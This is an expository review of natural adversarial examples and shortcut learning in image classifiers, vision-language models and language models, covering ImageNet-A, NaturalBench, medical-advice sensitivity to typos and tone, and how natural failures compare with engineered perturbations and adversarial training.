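On ordinary pictures, the background helps classifiers, but much less than the object does. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used annotators' boxes around the objects in ImageNet to mask either the object or everything else. ResNet-50 classified 75.75% of the intact pictures correctly, 68.02% with only the object showing, and 6.18% with only the background showing. Guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1%. Part of the drop from 75.75% to 68.02% may come from the masks, since the classifier was trained on full photographs, which seldom show an object surrounded by nothing.

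ResNet-50 is therefore much better than the grass-and-sand rule. But a filter will collect the pictures with misleading backgrounds even if few photographs have them.

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed that ImageNet-A's backgrounds were more cluttered and less typical than ImageNet's, with stingrays on the shore or in the air, and that the objects were often much smaller. They ran ResNeXt-50 on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-A pictures and used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that contribute most to a given label. The classifier got six right. In about 70% of the errors, the region supporting the wrong label did not overlap with the object. The classifier labeled one stingray a volcano with 87.8% confidence because of its surroundings, and it labeled a lynx on a wooden bridge a park bench.

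The researchers judged the overlap by eye, and a highlighted background doesn't prove that the classifier would have recognised the object without it. When they used Grad-CAM to find the regions supporting the correct label, it often highlighted the right part of the picture, so the information was available, but the score for the background was higher.

A stronger test changes how the classifier uses the picture. Li and colleagues built several classifiers into Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes boxes that may contain objects and then classifies each one. They used the label of the box with the highest confidence score as the answer for the whole picture. ResNeXt-101 classified 5.85% of ImageNet-A correctly by itself and 22.31% inside the detector. The detector works on larger images, so they also tested the plain classifier on larger images, which raised its score only to 7.43%.

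The comparison still favours the detector. Li and colleagues trained it on pictures from the 200 categories of ImageNet-A with a box drawn around the object, while an ordinary classifier gets no such boxes. The detector also enlarges whatever is inside each box. Its gain of about 16 points therefore combines the effects of a smaller background, a larger object and extra training information.

### Size, position and zooming

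An ImageNet classifier normally shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels long, then crops it to the central 224 by 224 square. An object a tenth as wide as that shorter side ends up about 26 pixels across. Fatima and colleagues calculated that objects in ImageNet fill about half of the picture on average, and most of them are near the centre. A classifier trained on these pictures therefore gets few examples of small objects.

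Taesiri and colleagues found that enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and cropping its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58% without any change to the network. Some of the gain would come from any change to the network or the image processing, because the pictures were chosen for being misclassified by a ResNet-50. That effect is probably small, since a newly trained ResNet-50 reached only 2.17%.

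The same researchers also tried 324 versions of every picture, at 36 scales and nine positions, and counted a picture as correct if the classifier got any of the 324 right. By this measure ResNet-50 scores 66.68% on ImageNet-A. The figure sounds like recognition, but it mostly reflects the number of attempts. A single random guess among the 200 categories is wrong with probability 199/200. All 324 guesses are wrong with probability (199/200)³²⁴, which is about 0.20, so guessing would succeed on about 80% of the pictures. (The paper puts the baseline at 100%, which assumes that no guess repeats an earlier one.)

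ResNet-50 falls below both baselines because neighbouring crops tend to get the same answer, so it makes far fewer than 324 different guesses. The 66.68% therefore doesn't measure how often ResNet-50 would recognise an object in a well-framed picture, since somebody who already knows the answer has to pick the crop. Nor does falling below the baselines mean that ResNet-50 is worse than chance at recognising objects.

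The count is more informative on ImageNet itself, where 324 random guesses among 1,000 categories would include the right one only about 28% of the time. AlexNet, a network from 2012, classified 90.03% of the pictures correctly in at least one crop, compared with 56.16% in the standard crop. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that later classifiers may have improved largely through better implicit zooming, and less through better features for describing objects. AlexNet's result is consistent with that, although it too depends on knowing which crop to trust.

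A method that does not need the correct labels gives a fairer figure. Taesiri and colleagues had ResNet-50 classify many enlarged crops of each image and kept the most confident prediction. This raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.21% (the baseline in this experiment) to 16.11%, close to the result for the plain centre crop.

The useful crops of ImageNet-A are mostly central. With any scale allowed, ResNet-50 scores about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst of the other eight positions, while the gap is one to five points on most of the other test sets. Taesiri and colleagues regard this central bias as a flaw in the benchmark, because a classifier could improve its score just by concentrating on the middle. The bias also implies that few ImageNet-A objects are hard to classify because they are off-centre.

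### Separating size, position and background

In unmodified photographs, small objects tend to come with a lot of background. Fatima and colleagues separated the two by making composite pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. They cut the object out of an ImageNet picture, had an image-editing model fill the hole, and pasted the object back at a chosen size, either in the centre or in the top right corner. Half of the composites use the object's original background, and the other half use a background from a different picture. The table gives the accuracy on the composites of a ResNet-50 that scores 76.13% on the unedited pictures.

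| Size of object | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 pixels | 65.87% | 64.16% | 46.58% | 46.57% |
| 84 × 84 pixels | 56.46% | 52.47% | 28.44% | 27.37% |
| 56 × 56 pixels | 38.62% | 32.53% | 8.71% | 7.03% |

Shrinking the object to 56 pixels, a sixteenth of the picture's area, cuts accuracy roughly in half even when the object stays in the centre of its own background. Swapping the background then lowers accuracy by another 30 points. Moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy by 6 points on its own background and by under 2 on a random one.

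Changing the background also hurts accuracy more when the object is small. At an object size of 112 pixels, ResNet-50 loses about 30% of the correct answers it gives on the object's own background when that background is replaced with a random one. At 56 pixels, it loses 77%. A smaller object provides less evidence to outweigh the background.

The composites are artificial, which probably makes the results worse than they would be for photographs. Fatima and colleagues pasted whole rectangles, which leave visible edges. Some backgrounds also contain other objects, so an answer that matches the background may be reasonable. The small objects are still large enough to recognise. After further training on composites of every type, a ResNet-50 got 54.45% right in the hardest group, which had small objects in the corner of a random background. It may have learned to look for pasted rectangles,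 but it still had to identify the objects in them.

Higher accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on the hardest ones. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe, which includes erasing and mixing parts of the training pictures, scored 80.33% on unedited pictures but 4.49% in the hardest group, where the older version scored 7.03%.

Li and colleagues did something similar with the real photographs of ImageNet-A. Ten volunteers drew boxes around the objects by hand. They discarded 127 of the 7,500 pictures because these showed several categories or because the volunteers couldn't find the object even when they knew the label. (One picture labelled "ambulance" has no ambulance in it.) The researchers then ran ResNet-50 on the contents of the boxes, first with each object at about its original size and then with the objects enlarged to fill the usual input. Together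 with their test of larger input images, this gives four combinations:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A | Object at original size | Object enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| With background | 0.00% | 3.91% |
| Background cropped away | 16.94% | 25.17% |

The 3.91% in one of the enlarged conditions comes from a ResNet-50 with some extra training on larger images, while the other figures come from the standard network. Still, removing the background raises accuracy far more than enlarging the object does, and doing both raises it by slightly more than the two gains combined. Enlarging the object helps more when it is very small. For the 868 objects that span between a sixteenth and an eighth of the frame, doubling the size of the cropped object raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

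### Unusual poses and other causes

Even after cropping, ResNet-50 misclassifies about three-quarters of ImageNet-A. It also fails on most pictures that had little background to begin with. In 2,140 of the 7,373 cropped pictures, the object spans more than half the width or height of the original frame, and ResNet-50 got only 11.92% of these right after cropping. The difficulty in these pictures must come mainly from the object's appearance or its label.

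Unusual poses are an obvious possible cause. Alcorn, Li and colleagues argued in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019) that familiar objects in strange poses easily fool neural networks. The swimming alligator whose label changes from frame to frame fits this explanation, since little else changes besides the position of the animal and the water around it. Among the cropped pictures, Li and colleagues found a chameleon that ResNet-50 labelled "lynx" and a red fox that it labelled "flamingo", and they suspect that unusual shapes caused both errors.

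The effect of pose is hard to measure from photographs alone. ResNet-50 gets 36.18% right on ObjectNet, a test set for which people photographed household objects from prescribed angles and against prescribed backgrounds. But ObjectNet changes the viewpoint, rotation and background together, so the low score could come from any of them. Taesiri and colleagues consider clutter a major reason, and enlarging the centre of the image does help. However, when they kept the most confident of many enlarged crops, ResNet-50's score rose from 0.21% to 16.11% on ImageNet-A but fell to 34.56% on ObjectNet. Framing seems to matter less on ObjectNet, so pose could account for more of the errors there.

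People can recognise most of what remains after cropping. Li and colleagues assembled ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 ImageNet-A pictures that ResNet-50 still gets wrong after they are cropped to frame the object about as tightly as ImageNet usually does. Two people identified 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample of 600, and both failed on the same 47 pictures. The best classifier compared, a version of EfficientNet-B7, scored 49.57% on the full set. Both people had practised on the categories and passed a screening test on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which two other candidates failed, so these results are for careful, prepared viewers.

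Taesiri and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale to build ImageNet-Hard. They took pictures from seven existing test sets and kept those misclassified in all 324 crops by CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on captioned images from the internet. They then removed unusable pictures, had students check 3,133 doubtful ones, and dropped some overlapping categories, such as "tub" and "bathtub". EfficientNet-L2, a large classifier with 88.40% accuracy on ImageNet, scored highest on the resulting set at 39.00%, and ResNet-50 scored 14.74%.

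Bad framing can't be the main reason CLIP fails on these pictures, but bad labels can, because filtration keeps mislabeled images. Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of the labels were faulty, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* later put the figure at 36%. If the higher estimate is right, a perfect classifier would score only about 64%, so EfficientNet-L2 falls about 25 points short of a perfect classifier, rather than the 61 points implied by its raw score.

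Many of its errors still look like failures to recognize the object. Taesiri and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare each wrong answer with the official label, and it classified 60.6% of the pairs as unrelated, such as "llama" and "plectrum". The other 39.4% were more closely related, such as two kinds of fish, and the researchers attribute some of these errors to debatable labels.

### How much each cause explains

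The cropping results suggest that, out of 100 ImageNet-A pictures, ResNet-50 can recognise about 17 once the background is removed and another 8 once the object is also enlarged. Up to about 10 might be mislabelled or too hard for people, judging by the students' estimated accuracy of 90%. That leaves at least 65 for texture, pose, partly hidden objects and anything else about the object itself. The experiments here can't separate these causes, because the texture tests used repainted images and ObjectNet varies pose and background together.

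The figure of 17 may understate the role of the background, since a rectangular crop still includes some of it and a picture can have more than one problem. With a small fox in a strange pose on a beach, the classifier may still fail after cropping because of the fox's size or pose, so the figure would leave out the beach's misleading effect.

The division also changes with the classifier. The version of EfficientNet-B7 that did best on ImageNet-A-Plus gets 44.73% of the original ImageNet-A right, and cropping raises this to 59.63%. CLIP gets 71.28% right from a single standard crop. Enlarging the centre of the picture helped every ImageNet-trained classifier that Taesiri and colleagues tested, but it lowered CLIP's score. They suspect that CLIP already does something equivalent to zooming internally, and note that it has trouble with objects in tight crops that leave out the surroundings.

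## Failures of language and vision-language models on ordinary questions

An ImageNet classifier is always asked which of 1,000 categories a picture shows. A language model such as GPT-4 answers whatever question someone types, and a vision-language model answers questions about pictures. A natural adversarial example for a vision-language model is therefore a picture together with a question. If a model correctly says that a photograph contains a dog but gets wrong whether the dog is facing the door, only the photograph with the second question is a natural adversarial example. *NaturalBench* (2024) uses this definition and adds that people must find the question easy.

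Strictly speaking, the question should also come from ordinary use, but none of the studies discussed here collected failures that real users encountered. NaturalBench uses real photographs, but a language model wrote its questions. Researchers wrote the items for the tests of word overlap, arithmetic and sentence form. In the medical studies, researchers altered patients' messages, some of which were real.

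### Finding photographs that models confuse

NaturalBench began with a search of Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, for pairs that existing models mix up. The search used CLIP and BLIP-2, which can both score how well a caption fits a picture. Two photographs and their captions give four scores. A model matches them correctly if it scores both correct pairings higher than both swapped ones.

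Suppose one photograph shows a dog jumping over a hurdle and another shows a dog standing beside one. CLIP might score the jumping dog 0.31 with its own caption but 0.33 with the caption about the standing dog. The pair is a mismatch because the wrong caption scored higher. Thirty thousand photographs form about 450 million pairs, so even rare confusions will occur. The researchers kept about 2,000 pairs that both models had mismatched, and annotators discarded about 800 of them because one caption fitted both pictures.

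ChatGPT then read each pair of captions and wrote two yes-or-no questions, one that had to be answered "yes" only for the first photograph and one only for the second. For the dogs, these could be "Is the dog jumping over the hurdle?" and "Is the dog standing beside the hurdle?" ChatGPT did not see the photographs, so it sometimes relied on a difference that existed only in the captions. For example, it asked whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform when the answer was "yes" for both photographs.

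To catch such mistakes, two annotators answered every question while looking at the photograph, with "unanswerable" as a third option. A question stayed only if both gave the intended answer. Together with photographs from a second collection, the remaining questions produced 7,600 English items, in 1,900 groups of two photographs and two questions. The researchers also made 2,400 items in Chinese and Hindi. The annotators worked about 500 hours in total at $14 an hour, or roughly $7,000.

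Most of the difficulty of *NaturalBench* comes from the search for confusing pairs. With randomly paired photographs, the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT answered all four questions correctly in 86.0% of the groups, compared with 15.9% for the confusing pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 72.5% on the random pairs and 38.3% on the confusing ones. Scores on *NaturalBench*, like those on ImageNet-A, therefore don't measure how often a model fails on everyday pictures.

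The researchers say they did not select questions that any particular question-answering model got wrong. But many of the models they tested, including LLaVA-NeXT, process images with a version of CLIP, so they may have inherited the confusions the search was designed to find. This can't fully explain the poor results, because models with other image encoders also do badly.

### Why the model has to use the picture

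Models can answer many questions in older visual benchmarks without seeing the picture. One benchmark asks "Is there a black giraffe in the image?", and anyone who knows what giraffes look like will guess "no". In other benchmarks, some answers are much more common than others. In an early dataset, the answer to questions beginning "Do you see a..." was "yes" 87% of the time. Researchers trained GPT-3.5, a language model, on half of the questions and answers from each of six benchmarks, without the pictures. On the other halves, it did much better than chance, and sometimes as well as a vision-language model trained with the pictures.

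Pairing the photographs removes this advantage. A model that ignores the photograph gives the same answer to "Is the dog jumping over the hurdle?" for both, so it is right once and wrong once. A model that ignores the question also gets one of its two answers wrong, because the two questions about each photograph have opposite answers.

The main measure is group accuracy, which gives a point only if all four answers in a group are right. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the individual answers right but has a group accuracy of zero. Random guessing gives (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, including on the multiple-choice items, which have only two options. GPT-3.5 without pictures did no better than random guessing, even after training on half of the benchmark.

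| | Individual answers correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| BLIP-2 (smaller version) | 56.2% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 79.9% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% |

GPT-4o was the best model in the original comparison, and the two models with higher accuracy date from 2025. Its group accuracy is 52.5 points below people's, but part of that gap arises because a group counts as correct only if all four answers are right. A model that gets each answer right with probability 0.816, independently of the others, will get all four right about 44% of the time. GPT-4o got 18.4% of individual answers wrong and people got 2.5% wrong, so it made about seven times as many mistakes. o3 made between five and six times as many as people.

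No single skill accounts for these errors. The researchers tagged every question with the skills it requires, such as recognising colours, counting or comparing. GPT-4o's scores across all the skills lie within about nine points of each other, though it did relatively poorly on questions about which way something faces, such as whether two people are looking in the same direction.

### Giving the same answer to both photographs

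BLIP-2 has lower group accuracy than random guessing because it often gives the same answer for both photographs. The researchers found that most of the models favor one answer in this way, often "yes" or, in multiple-choice questions, "B".

A model can give the same answer for two photographs even when it detects the difference between them. If it gives "yes" a probability of 95% for the jumping dog and 70% for the standing dog, it answers "yes" both times, although it has ranked the photographs correctly. To measure how often this happens, the researchers moved the cut-off for each question so that the model had to give different answers for the two photographs. GPT-4o then got both answers right for 94.0% of the questions, up from 65.0%. When they set the cut-off so that each group had two "yes" and two "no" answers, its group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%.

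These higher figures depend on knowing that a second photograph has the opposite answer, which a real user asking about one photograph wouldn't know. The adjustment also raises the chance of guessing correctly, from 25% to 50% for both answers to a question and from 6.25% to about 17% for a whole group. Even so, GPT-4o scores far above chance, so it usually has some information about the detail in question.

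Correcting the bias without knowing the pairs is much harder. Using the single cut-off that worked best for the whole benchmark raised GPT-4o's group accuracy only from 40.5% to 40.7%. The right cut-off seems to differ from question to question, since a single cut-off would have fixed most of the errors if the model leaned towards "yes" by a fixed amount.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, helped more. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a random half of the English items, its group accuracy on the other half rose by about 10 points, though it still scored far below people. LLaVA-1.5 gained 9 points. Both halves came from the same process, so some of the gain may reflect practice with this style of question. The researchers did not test whether the gain carried over to pictures and questions collected in another way.

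### Visual questions in 2026

The scores in *NaturalBench* cover models only up to 2025, so evidence about newer ones must come from other tests. *CDH-Bench* (2026) examines a related error, answering from common sense instead of from the picture. It compares accuracy on pictures that fit common sense with accuracy on pictures that contradict it. GPT-5.4 answered 93.33% of yes-or-no questions correctly for the first kind but only 63.67% for the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such drop, scoring 87.67% and 90.33%, but it did lose about seven points on multiple-choice questions.

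Models often misread clocks, which are more ordinary inputs than pictures that contradict common sense. On ClockBench, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.6% of the time, according to *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. Models do better on other visual tasks. *Vision Evals* (2026), from Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, lists an average of 89.4% over five tasks for Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first on counting and on reading text.

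Models in 2026 still fail on some visual questions that people find simple, and how often they fail depends heavily on the model and the task. These scores can't replace a NaturalBench result, because the tests select their pictures differently.

### Word overlap and irrelevant clauses

Shortcuts in text often involve the form of a sentence. In the SNLI and MNLI inference task, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the lawyer", even though they contain the same words. A model that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other will get this wrong. It can still do well on an ordinary test, where a sentence that follows from another does tend to share words with it.

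McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote sentence pairs to expose such rules in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) and found that language models of the time often relied on them. Le Bras and colleagues later tested RoBERTa on this dataset, called HANS. Both sets of results are for models from 2019 and 2020, so we can't infer from them whether a 2026 model would make the same mistake.

Another shortcut on arithmetic problems is to use every number, because school exercises rarely contain one that the solution doesn't need. Suppose a baker sells 12 loaves on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, and her cousin buys 4 of Tuesday's loaves. She has sold 21 loaves, but a model that takes this shortcut may subtract the 4. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) found that irrelevant clauses like the one about the cousin made models less accurate.

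Models have become much better at mathematics since then. Stanford HAI reports that Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. This is a good reason not to apply error rates from 2024 to current models, though olympiad problems don't test whether irrelevant clauses still cause errors.

### When sentence form stands in for subject matter

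Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a less obvious shortcut. If geography questions in the training data usually have one grammatical pattern, a model may learn to treat the pattern itself as a sign of geography. In their example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech.

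To test whether training can produce this shortcut, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly available language model, on 21,606 sentences stating facts from Wikipedia. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern. They tested the models with each subject's own pattern and with another subject's, and varied the wording in five ways. The table gives the largest model's accuracy and uses the Paris question to illustrate the wordings.

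| Wording | Illustration | Pattern of the right subject | Pattern of another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

The design of the training data partly explains the drop from 94% to 40%. The researchers wrote every training sentence to mean roughly "X is related to Y", so that no word would reveal the subject. This made the pattern the main clue to whether a sentence about a film should give its director or its genre, and a model had to use it to do well in training. When the pattern changes, it is no longer clear which fact belongs in the sentence.

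The antonyms are better evidence, because reversing the meaning of key words made almost no difference to the model's answers as long as the pattern stayed the same. With random words, however, accuracy fell to 13%. After this training, the model could ignore some of a sentence's meaning, but it seldom got the right answer from the pattern alone.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same shortcut in models they had not fine-tuned. One task was to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, with instructions written from several templates. For each tweet, they called a template "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with it and "cross-domain" if it did not. After they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with the in-domain templates and 36% with the cross-domain ones. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% and 48%.

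This way of sorting makes a gap likely whatever the cause. If a model gets a tweet wrong with one template, it will probably get it wrong again when a few words change to synonyms, perhaps because the instruction is confusing. A model that relied on the pattern should also keep answering correctly when the words stop making sense, but OLMo-2-7B, the only model known to have trained on this data, scored 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words on its in-domain templates. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they don't know what those models trained on.

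The fine-tuning experiment shows that training can create the shortcut, but the evidence that released models use it is weaker. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so their results do not show whether the models of 2026 still have the problem.

### Typos and tone in medical questions

People who ask a medical question online make typing errors, exaggerate and hedge. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether writing this way changes a language model's advice. They used 147 real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions, and 61 cancer cases that GPT-4 wrote. They left out cases in which the patient's sex matters medically.

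The researchers altered each message in nine ways. Simple programs inserted typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed all the letters to upper or lower case. The language model Llama-3-8B changed or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the text in uncertain or "colorful" (more dramatic) language. These changes imitate messages that a patient could have written. They are not engineered perturbations, because nobody computed them to make a model err.

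Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, answered every version three times. Llama-3-8B then labeled each answer by whether it told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral. Models choose words partly at random, so their advice can vary even when the message stays the same. The researchers measured this variation by repeating the original questions, and the figures below are percentage-point increases above it. The last column covers cases in which the model switched to recommending self-care although clinicians had judged that the patient needed more.

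| Alteration | Advice on self-care changed | Wrongly switched to self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Tone had the largest effect. In the Reddit set, the colorful messages were about 10% longer than the originals and the uncertain ones about 4% longer, so Llama-3-8B may have added something a doctor would consider relevant, although the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. Changes to spelling, spacing and letter case don't raise this concern because they don't alter the medical content. Typos changed the advice about as often as swapping the patient's gender did, but led to fewer wrong recommendations of self-care. Advice about seeing a clinician or getting a test changed less, by about three points on average.

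In a second experiment, the same four models diagnosed patients in 1,333 cases, mostly in the style of medical licensing exams. Accuracy fell by about seven points on average after the alterations. The drop was almost the same when a model read the whole case at once (7.5 points) as when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns (7.6 points). Conversation therefore doesn't seem to be the cause, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that it makes the problem worse.

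Doctors might also change their advice when a patient writes differently. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared clinicians with models and found that changes of gender and style affected the models' treatment recommendations more. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) made a larger comparison, using 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and about 226,000 answers from five models. This time GPT-4o rewrote the messages, changing only gender and tone. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

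On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the physicians 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians did so 90.5% of the time. The physicians' figure is inflated because their own votes helped decide the majority, so GPT-4o made no more mistakes than they did on these messages. Its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the messages used colorful language. Part of that drop may come from the mix of cases, since the researchers changed the tone of only the Reddit posts and the cancer cases.

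A stricter comparison uses only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the alteration, and measures each model on the same cases before and after. The changes in accuracy, averaged over the four alterations, were:

| | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
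| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians were stable partly because the researchers picked the cases on which the majority had not changed. The models' losses are still informative, since the physicians had judged that the right advice was the same. MedGemma, the least affected model, was also the least accurate on the original messages, so stability alone doesn't make a model's advice good.

The two studies seem to disagree about the direction of the errors. In the 2025 study, the alterations led models to recommend too little care, while in the 2026 study most models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, often more so after the alterations. This is partly because the 2025 study specifically counted switches towards less care, and a model whose advice becomes less consistent will switch more often in both directions. The 2025 researchers also warned that they were not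 claiming that a given alteration would reliably push advice one way.

None of the five models in *Sense and Sensitivity* dates from 2026, and the study did not test typos, so neither result necessarily holds for current models. Gourabathina and colleagues also acknowledge that they generated the changes in tone rather than observing them in real messages. A direct measurement would need messages as patients typed them, with physicians' judgements of what each patient should do.

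## How natural failures differ from engineered perturbations

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines the error set, E, as all possible inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A natural failure occurs when an input x, drawn at random from ordinary use, falls in E, so the rate of natural failures is the probability P(x ∈ E). Adversarial filtration instead deliberately selects inputs from E.

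An attacker starts from one input that the classifier gets right and looks for a point of E close to it. The usual way to write this is:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, L is the loss, δ is the perturbation (the amounts added to the picture's colour values) and ε is the largest size allowed for δ. There are several ways to measure that size, including the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. To find δ, the attacker calculates how a slight change in each colour value would affect the loss, moves every value in the direction that raises the loss, trims δ if its size exceeds ε, and repeats.

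The rate of natural failures therefore depends on how often ordinary inputs land in E, while an attacker's success depends on how near E is to a given input. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a network that correctly classifies 94.78% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. When an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, the network's accuracy falls to 0%. Conversely, a classifier that no small perturbation could fool might still label every cow on a beach a camel.

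### Comparing the two

| | Natural failures | Engineered perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Choose among inputs that already exist | Compute a change to one input |
| Size of change | No change to the input | Usually a strict limit, such as 1/255 per colour value |
| What people see | A recognisable object, often in an odd setting | Usually no difference from the original |
| Transfer | Across all the model families tested on ImageNet-A | Mostly within one model family |
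| Frequency | Depends on where people use the model | Almost never by chance, but on nearly any input if someone tries |
| Remedy | Adversarial training alone does little | Adversarial training helps, within limits |

Natural failures take much more searching to find than engineered ones. Hendrycks and colleagues kept about one dragonfly picture in every thousand they downloaded, whereas an attacker who can inspect the network seldom needs to try a second picture. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP in ten steps per picture, changing no colour value by more than 1/255, the smallest difference an ordinary digital picture can store. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.75% to 1.14%, so the attack succeeded on about 98% of the pictures CLIP had classified correctly.

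Natural failures seem to transfer between models more readily than engineered perturbations do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison of 18 classifiers by Su and colleagues, in which most small perturbations computed for one model fooled only models of the same family. The photographs in ImageNet-A also cause errors in vision transformers, which have no convolutions, although a small transformer called DeiT classifies 19.0% of them correctly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ImageNet-A's strict filter favours errors that transfer. Perturbations selected with such a filter would presumably transfer more too.

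Resistance to natural failures does not seem to make a model resistant to attacks. Xing and colleagues tested ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP that classifies 29.71% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with about 2% for a newly trained ResNet-50. Under the same 1/255 attack, its accuracy drops to 0.09%. On ObjectNet, which has odd angles and backgrounds, its accuracy drops from 33.28% to 0.12%. ViT-B/32 dates from 2021 and is a modest performer by current standards, so these results may not hold for the best models of 2026.

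### What adversarial training does to natural failures

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the training loop. For every training picture, the procedure first finds a perturbation that raises the loss, then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the perturbed picture:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. This makes networks considerably harder to fool with small perturbations. If natural failures were the same weakness in another form, it should help with them as well.

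Adversarial training doesn't appear to help models with natural adversarial examples. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and got 1.68% accuracy, compared with 2.17% for ordinary training. The difference is about 37 pictures out of 7,500, which is too small to show real harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. Li and colleagues credit adversarial training with a slight improvement on natural adversarial examples, and say it doesn't help more because such examples are difficult to synthesise. For example, perturbing a picture of a cow on grass doesn't produce a picture of a cow on sand.

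*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that adversarial training can make models rely more on shortcuts. It analyses a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. "Core" features determine the answer, and the rest are shortcut features. An attacker can shift the model's output by at most ε times the size of the list of weights. That size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights for an ℓ2 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack.

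Suppose that one shortcut feature is a perfect copy of one core feature in the training data. The model can put all its weight on the core feature or share it between the two, and its predictions will be the same. The attacker's power will not be:

| Weights (core, shortcut) | Power of an ℓ2 attack | Power of an ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 ε | 1.00 ε |
| ½ and ½ | 0.71 ε | 1.00 ε |
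| ½ and ¼, if the shortcut's values are twice as large | 0.56 ε | 0.75 ε |

When a model splits its weight between the shortcut and other features, an ℓ2 attacker has to spread a fixed budget over more features, so adversarial training rewards the model for using the shortcut. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so splitting the weight helps only if the shortcut feature has the larger scale. In both cases, the model that relies on the shortcut does worse once the shortcut stops correlating with the label.

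Photographs don't divide so neatly into separate features, so Moayeri and colleagues also tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets. Using ImageNet-9, Xiao and colleagues' set of pictures with swapped backgrounds, they measured how much accuracy fell when the new background came from a random category instead of the object's own. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, as did five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The ResNet-50 with the strongest ℓ2 training lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

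In Waterbirds, another set of composites, 95% of the training pictures show land birds over land or water birds over water. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background did not match the bird. This evidence of a larger loss is fairly strong for ℓ2 training, but the ℓ∞ result is close to chance. Both results agree with the linear analysis.

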